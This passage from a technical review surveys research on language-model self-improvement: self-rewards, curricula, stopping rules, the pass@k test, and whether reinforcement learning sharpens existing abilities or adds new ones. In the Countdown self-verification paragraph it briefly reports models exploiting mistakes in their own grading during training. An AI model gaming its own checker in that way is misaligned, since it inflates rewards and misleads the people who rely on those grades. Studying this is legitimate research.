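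Suppose $\gamma=0.05$ and $K/\sqrt n=0.2$. Starting from an accuracy of 0.30, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 0.58, 0.69 and 0.71 over three rounds, then levels off. Four times as many questions would raise this ceiling to about 0.84. If the model starts below about 0.05, it produces too few correct answers for the guarantee to rise. A model that starts above the ceiling is not guaranteed to improve either. Because $F$ is a lower bound, real accuracy can be higher.

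Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on GSM8K and on the easier problems from a second set, DeepMind Mathematics. The figures are percentages correct:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | DeepMind before | DeepMind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.96 | 2.68 | 18.89 | 36.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.07 | 5.61 | 37.00 | 54.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.52 | 30.67 | 85.11 | 92.78 |
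| Qwen3-32B | 38.59 | 43.77 | 97.89 | 96.69 |

The pattern fits the theory, with the largest gains at moderate starting accuracy and small losses at the extremes. However, the GSM8K scores are strangely low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored over 85% in the experiments described earlier, so the setup here must have limited the models somehow, and part of the improvement may come from adapting to that setup.

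Even with an outside check, a model can get worse if it has too little data. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, while with 2,400 questions it rose to 30.7%. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised it further, to 32.9%.

Starting with easier questions can also increase the number of correct answers, because improving on these first makes the model more successful on harder ones. In theory, this approach is better when difficulty increases moderately between rounds and there are enough questions. If difficulty increases too much between rounds, the model again gets too few correct answers.

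Liu and colleagues compared an even mixture of difficulties with schedules that moved from easy to hard over three rounds. They reported results for ten types of problem and left out those where the schedule made little difference. Moving entirely from one difficulty to the next improved results on six types and worsened them on four, with changes ranging from −6.6 to +10.6 points. A less strict schedule, which kept some questions of every difficulty in each round, matched or beat the even mixture on nine of the ten. Shifting the mixture gradually is probably best.

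When there is no answer key, a model may still check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression using given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base graded their own expressions against a list of rules. Using these grades as the reward worked much better than using average log-probability. The grades became less accurate around step 200, as the models began to exploit mistakes in their own checking, but their accuracy later recovered while real performance kept rising.

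The result depended on the checker's ability to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% to above 80% and worked with both grading prompts, while the base version worked with only one. He and colleagues treat self-verification as an external reward, but here the grade comes from the model itself, so it can change during training. A program could check Countdown expressions perfectly and would be the better checker where one is available.

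### What to monitor and when to stop

The most reliable way to decide when to stop training is to track accuracy on held-out problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, was enough to stop near the peak, and accuracy on their other test sets peaked at almost the same step. With one response per problem, the standard error for a set this size is nearly 4 points at 50% accuracy. Sampling several responses per problem reduces this error, and it is safer to wait for a decline across several checkpoints before treating it as real.

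Several other measurements need no correct answers:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Self-reward and KL divergence from the base model | Both jump within a few steps |
| Final answers to different questions | The same answer keeps appearing on unrelated questions |
| Response length and repetition | Responses become very short or start to repeat |
| Share of responses with a usable answer | A steady fall |

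Entropy is harder to interpret. It falls during successful training too, and in Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run it rose sharply after step 15. A change in either direction is a reason to read some responses, but doesn't by itself justify stopping.

Frequent checkpoints make it possible to return to the best one, since a collapse can happen within a few dozen steps. With labels, training can stop once held-out accuracy has clearly passed its peak. Without labels, it makes sense to stop when nearly all the votes are unanimous, because little training signal remains. It also makes sense to stop when self-reward and KL divergence first jump together, and to keep a checkpoint from before the jump.

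## Telling sharpening from new ability

Held-out accuracy can show that training helped, but not how. If training only sharpened the model, the gains come from problems the base model could already solve some of the time. A model with a new ability would also solve problems the base model almost never solves.

Researchers mostly debate whether training sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones in the context of reinforcement learning with outside rewards for correct answers, but the question also matters for self-improvement. If this training mostly sharpens, a good self-reward could in principle achieve much of the same gain. Otherwise, the possible gain from self-training is probably smaller.

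### The pass@k test

The usual test compares pass@k before and after training. If training only sharpens the model's distribution, pass@1 rises, but the base model matches or overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. On problem 1, the base model gives the correct response with probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones with probability 0.1 each. On problem 2, it gives the correct response with probability 0.02, one wrong response with probability 0.28, and seven others with probability 0.1 each. Sharpening to the power distribution with exponent 4 raises accuracy on problem 1 to 92% and lowers it on problem 2 to about 0.002%:

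| Attempts | Base model, problem 1 (%) | Base model, problem 2 (%) | Base model, average (%) | Sharpened model, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 7.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 27.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 50.3 |

The base model overtakes at seven attempts. The sharpened model would need about 30,000 attempts for an even chance on problem 2.

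Drawing exactly $k$ responses gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. It is better to draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem. This is the chance that a random set of $k$ of the $n$ responses contains a correct one.

### What pass@k cannot show

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve 23% of problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model may benefit more from luck than the same model after reinforcement learning, because its answers vary more. In the AIME experiments of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 16 responses contained an average of 9.4 different final answers before reinforcement learning and 8.0 after. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for code, because a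 random program rarely passes a set of tests.

If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, one can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. The true chance is almost never exactly zero, since a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability. Whether an ability is new is therefore partly a matter of degree. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, one could call that extreme sharpening, but nobody would have found the response in practice by sampling from the base model.

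Average scores can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. Two models with the same pass@256 may solve different problems, so it helps to compare which problems each one solves as well.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues ran the test on a wide range of models. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested code generation and mathematics problems that include images. Both models in each comparison had the same prompt, response limit and temperature of 0.6, with up to 1,024 attempts on the hardest benchmarks.

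The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

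Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess and one ambiguous case, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

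Such checks are not perfect. One of the two AIME responses the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. The figures are percentages solved:

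| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts, all six matched or slightly beat the base model on MATH500, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test problems. A fairer summary is that training raised pass@1 a lot and at first left pass@256 about the same, but longer training lowered pass@256.

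A loss of variety explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model at large $k$. A model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its own base model across the range of $k$. This makes sense because a teacher's responses can contain solutions that the student would never sample.

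The paper makes the stronger claim that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models. Part of the evidence is that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, but this was tested on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when a response contains a decisive step that the base model would rarely produce. In a 1,000-token response, lowering one token's probability from 1 to 0.001 raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

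These experiments all used correct answers, rather than a self-reward, to determine which responses became more likely. They suggest that much of the gain at small $k$ comes from greater reliability, which a self-reward might also provide. But they don't show that a self-reward could have favored the same responses.

### Why GRPO neglects rare correct responses

The decline at large $k$ may come partly from the training algorithm. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied GRPO on formal proofs in Lean, where a program can check every step, which rules out lucky guesses. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16, but the trained model fell behind the base model as attempts approached 512.

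GRPO limits how far an update can push each response. Once a correct response's probability has risen by a fraction $\epsilon$, typically 0.2, it stops contributing to the update. If every correct response reached that limit, a model's chance of solving a problem would rise from $p_0$ to about $(1+\epsilon)p_0$, giving

$$\text{pass@}N\approx 1-\big(1-(1+\epsilon)p_0\big)^N.$$

With $p_0=1/2$, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 is already almost 100%. With $p_0=1/512$, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@N therefore requires raising the probability of correct responses that appear about once in $N$ attempts.

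GRPO mostly failed to make rare correct responses more likely. For the first 800 training problems, He, Fried and Welleck ranked each group of 32 responses by probability and checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. The likeliest correct responses usually became more likely, while the rarest almost never did. They attribute this bias to the way the optimizer works, since nothing in GRPO's objective favors likely responses.

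Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives a correct response

$$r=1-0.25\cdot\frac{G-\text{rank}}{G},$$

where $G$ is the group size and a higher rank means a less likely response. In a group of 32, the reward ranges from about 0.76 for the likeliest response to 1 for the rarest. Wrong responses still get zero. Taking more update steps on each batch also helps, because the likely responses reach their limit first and later steps then act on the rare ones. However, this makes training slower.

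The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method solved within 32 attempts. Each model saw every theorem only once, so the theorems were new to it at the time:

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two update steps per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward, two update steps per batch | 8,065 |

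The corrected versions also used a stronger KL penalty. A control with only the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large $N$ but didn't improve much on the base model, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gains. In a larger run with both corrections, pass@128 on the held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

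Training with outside rewards therefore need not cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. But the correction depends on a checker that can recognize a rare response as correct. Like the novelty bonus, it would counteract a self-reward based on log-probability. One might be able to combine it with majority vote by favoring unusual reasoning that leads to the most common answer, but He, Fried and Welleck did not test this.

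### Sharpening and task rewards in the same framework

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, make the comparison most relevant to self-improvement. They kept the reinforcement learning method, models and training problems the same and changed only the objective. One version rewarded the base model's log-probability and another rewarded correct answers. Two more targeted the power distribution, one on its own and one combined with a reward for correctness.

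They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000 steps and tested it on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent:

| Reward and checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
| Log-probability, best checkpoint | 35.4 / 60.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 13.6 / 30.0 |
| Log-probability, last checkpoint | 12.0 / 23.3 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 4.9 / 10.0 |
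| Correct answers, best checkpoint | 43.4 / 64.4 | 29.0 / 48.9 | 16.6 / 26.7 |
| Correct answers, last checkpoint | 40.9 / 66.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |

Rewarding correct answers was stable and gave the highest pass@1 on all three tests. Rewarding log-probability helped at first, then made the model much worse than before training. The log-probability reward kept rising as performance fell, so the optimizer was working and the objective caused the decline.

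The bias toward short responses again caused the collapse. Sharpening no longer collapsed when Mittal and colleagues made two smaller models always generate to a fixed length during training, so that stopping early gave no advantage. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 at the last checkpoint was 44.5%, compared with 1.9% without the fixed length. The untrained model scored 38.2%, and rewarding correct answers in the same fixed-length setup raised this to 50.6%, so sharpening achieved about half of that gain. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it achieved about a quarter. On Minerva, sharpening Llama did slightly better than rewarding correct answers (18.3% against 17.3%).

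Much of the difference in the main comparison therefore comes from one flawed self-reward. Mittal and colleagues did not test majority vote, which doesn't directly reward short responses and usually selects better answers. Their results are strong evidence against prolonged training on raw log-probability, but weaker evidence about sharpening in general.

A higher pass@16, the usual test, is not enough to show that a model has learned something new. Training on log-probability, without an outside reward, raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 substantially, from 45.6% for the untrained model to 60.0% at the best checkpoint. One possible reason is that shorter responses are more likely to finish within the token limit. On the other two competitions, this model did slightly better than the best checkpoint trained on correct answers, but with about 30 problems per competition, the differences are only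 one or two problems.

For the smaller Qwen model, correct answers produced the pattern expected from sharpening. Pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 58.3% to 66.9%, while pass@16 hardly moved, from 87.5% to 87.9%.

Combining the two objectives rarely helped. The combined target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer. With $\alpha=4$, the final Qwen3-4B model scored 24.1% on AIME 2024 with $\beta=0.01$ and 40.1% with $\beta=0.0001$. Setting $\beta=0.01$ already multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{100}$, but the log-probabilities of long responses can differ by more than 100, and $\alpha=4$ quadruples those differences. The correctness reward probably has to outweigh a very large preference for short responses.

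### Gains on tasks that base models almost never solve

The best evidence for new ability comes from tasks where the base model almost never succeeds. ProRL, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported that this expanded what models could solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the expansion was on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of training steps, the gains shrank and performance sometimes declined.

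This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose longer training runs lowered pass@256. Their base model could already solve most of the mathematics problems given 256 attempts, so training could lose more coverage than it could gain.

Large mixed training sets make it hard to know where a new skill came from, so *RL Grokking Recipe* uses families of synthetic problems that require unfamiliar strategies. On one family, staged reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve every problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable training curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

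Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT operations. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid short solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The multi-step shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had never required. Greater reliability on problems the model could already solve does not easily explain these results.

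In synthetic experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, fine-tuning on correct samples improved the model early on, but the gains then leveled off. This method explored plenty of alternatives, many of them invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that it could reuse. Whether new strategies emerged also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, so "new" here means new combinations of existing skills.

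*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with another synthetic task. It first fine-tuned models to reason forward from the given values, backward from the goal, or with a random mixture of the two. Each strategy suited one of the two types of problem. Reinforcement learning then made the models that had learned only one strategy better at using it on longer problems, but their accuracy leveled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. The mixed model did better because reinforcement learning could select the right strategy for each problem. None of the models developed a strategy that was missing from its fine-tuning data.

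The disagreement may depend on whether a better strategy can be built from steps the model already knows. Circuit simplification rewards short solutions, so a model can move from longer solutions to shorter ones. A model that has only seen forward reasoning may have no similar way to reach backward reasoning.

All of these studies used outside feedback, which seems especially important for difficult tasks. Early in training, most responses are wrong, so a self-reward could easily favor an invalid shortcut.

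### The decisions a base model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues, who found that power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, also looked for the choices behind the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on correct answers, after removing problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. Their method, RL-Replace, then compares the base and trained models' most likely next tokens given the same text so far. If the tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

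The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of its improvement in pass@1. "A few decisions" is relative, since the average response had 6,217 tokens and so included about 250 replacements. The table shows several interventions on the same 120 AIME problems, with the same prompt, token limit and number of samples:

| How the response is written | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
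|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| RL-Replace | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain, so that part requires no new mathematical ability. The opening probably leads the base model to write in a style associated with more careful reasoning.

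The third row directly tests sharpening at the positions that matter most. Choosing the base model's top token there added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, while choosing the trained model's token added 5.2. So training did more than sharpen the base model's distribution at those positions; it shifted the model toward tokens that the base model did not rank first.

Most of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and reflective words such as "Wait" made up less than 3% of them in the successful responses that Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined. Inserting such words by fixed rules made the base model worse. For instance, forcing "Wait" after certain formulas lowered pass@1 to 4.48%. The benefit seems to depend on which change is made and where.

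They also compared the models with many more attempts. The figures are percentages of the 120 problems solved:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Replace | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 60.96 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 58.09 | 68.33 |
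| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 60.64 | 66.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-Replace | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 64.20 | 72.50 |

The base models caught up with the trained models between 128 and 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But RL-Replace kept nearly all of the pass@1 gain and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. Mixing complete responses from the two 4B models, with the same pass@1, reached only 61.45%. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful even when its pass@256 is no better than the base model's, so the pass@k test can understate what training contributed.

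Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created reasoning the base model could never produce. A token that the base model doesn't rank first may still rank second. At 256 attempts, RL-Replace led the 4B base model by 5.9 points, but the 95% interval, from −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero. RL-Replace also runs both models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computation.

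The most useful result for self-improvement may be that the base model's confidence helps locate the positions where training changes the next-token probabilities most. The classifier that Zhang, Lu and colleagues also used to guide power sampling relies mainly on that confidence. It ranked one of these positions above a randomly chosen other position about 97% of the time. The base model's uncertainty therefore shows where a decision matters, but the model's top choice there is often not the one that training on correct answers would favor. A self-reward has to identify better choices by comparing complete responses. Majority voting can sometimes do this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would favor the same tokens.
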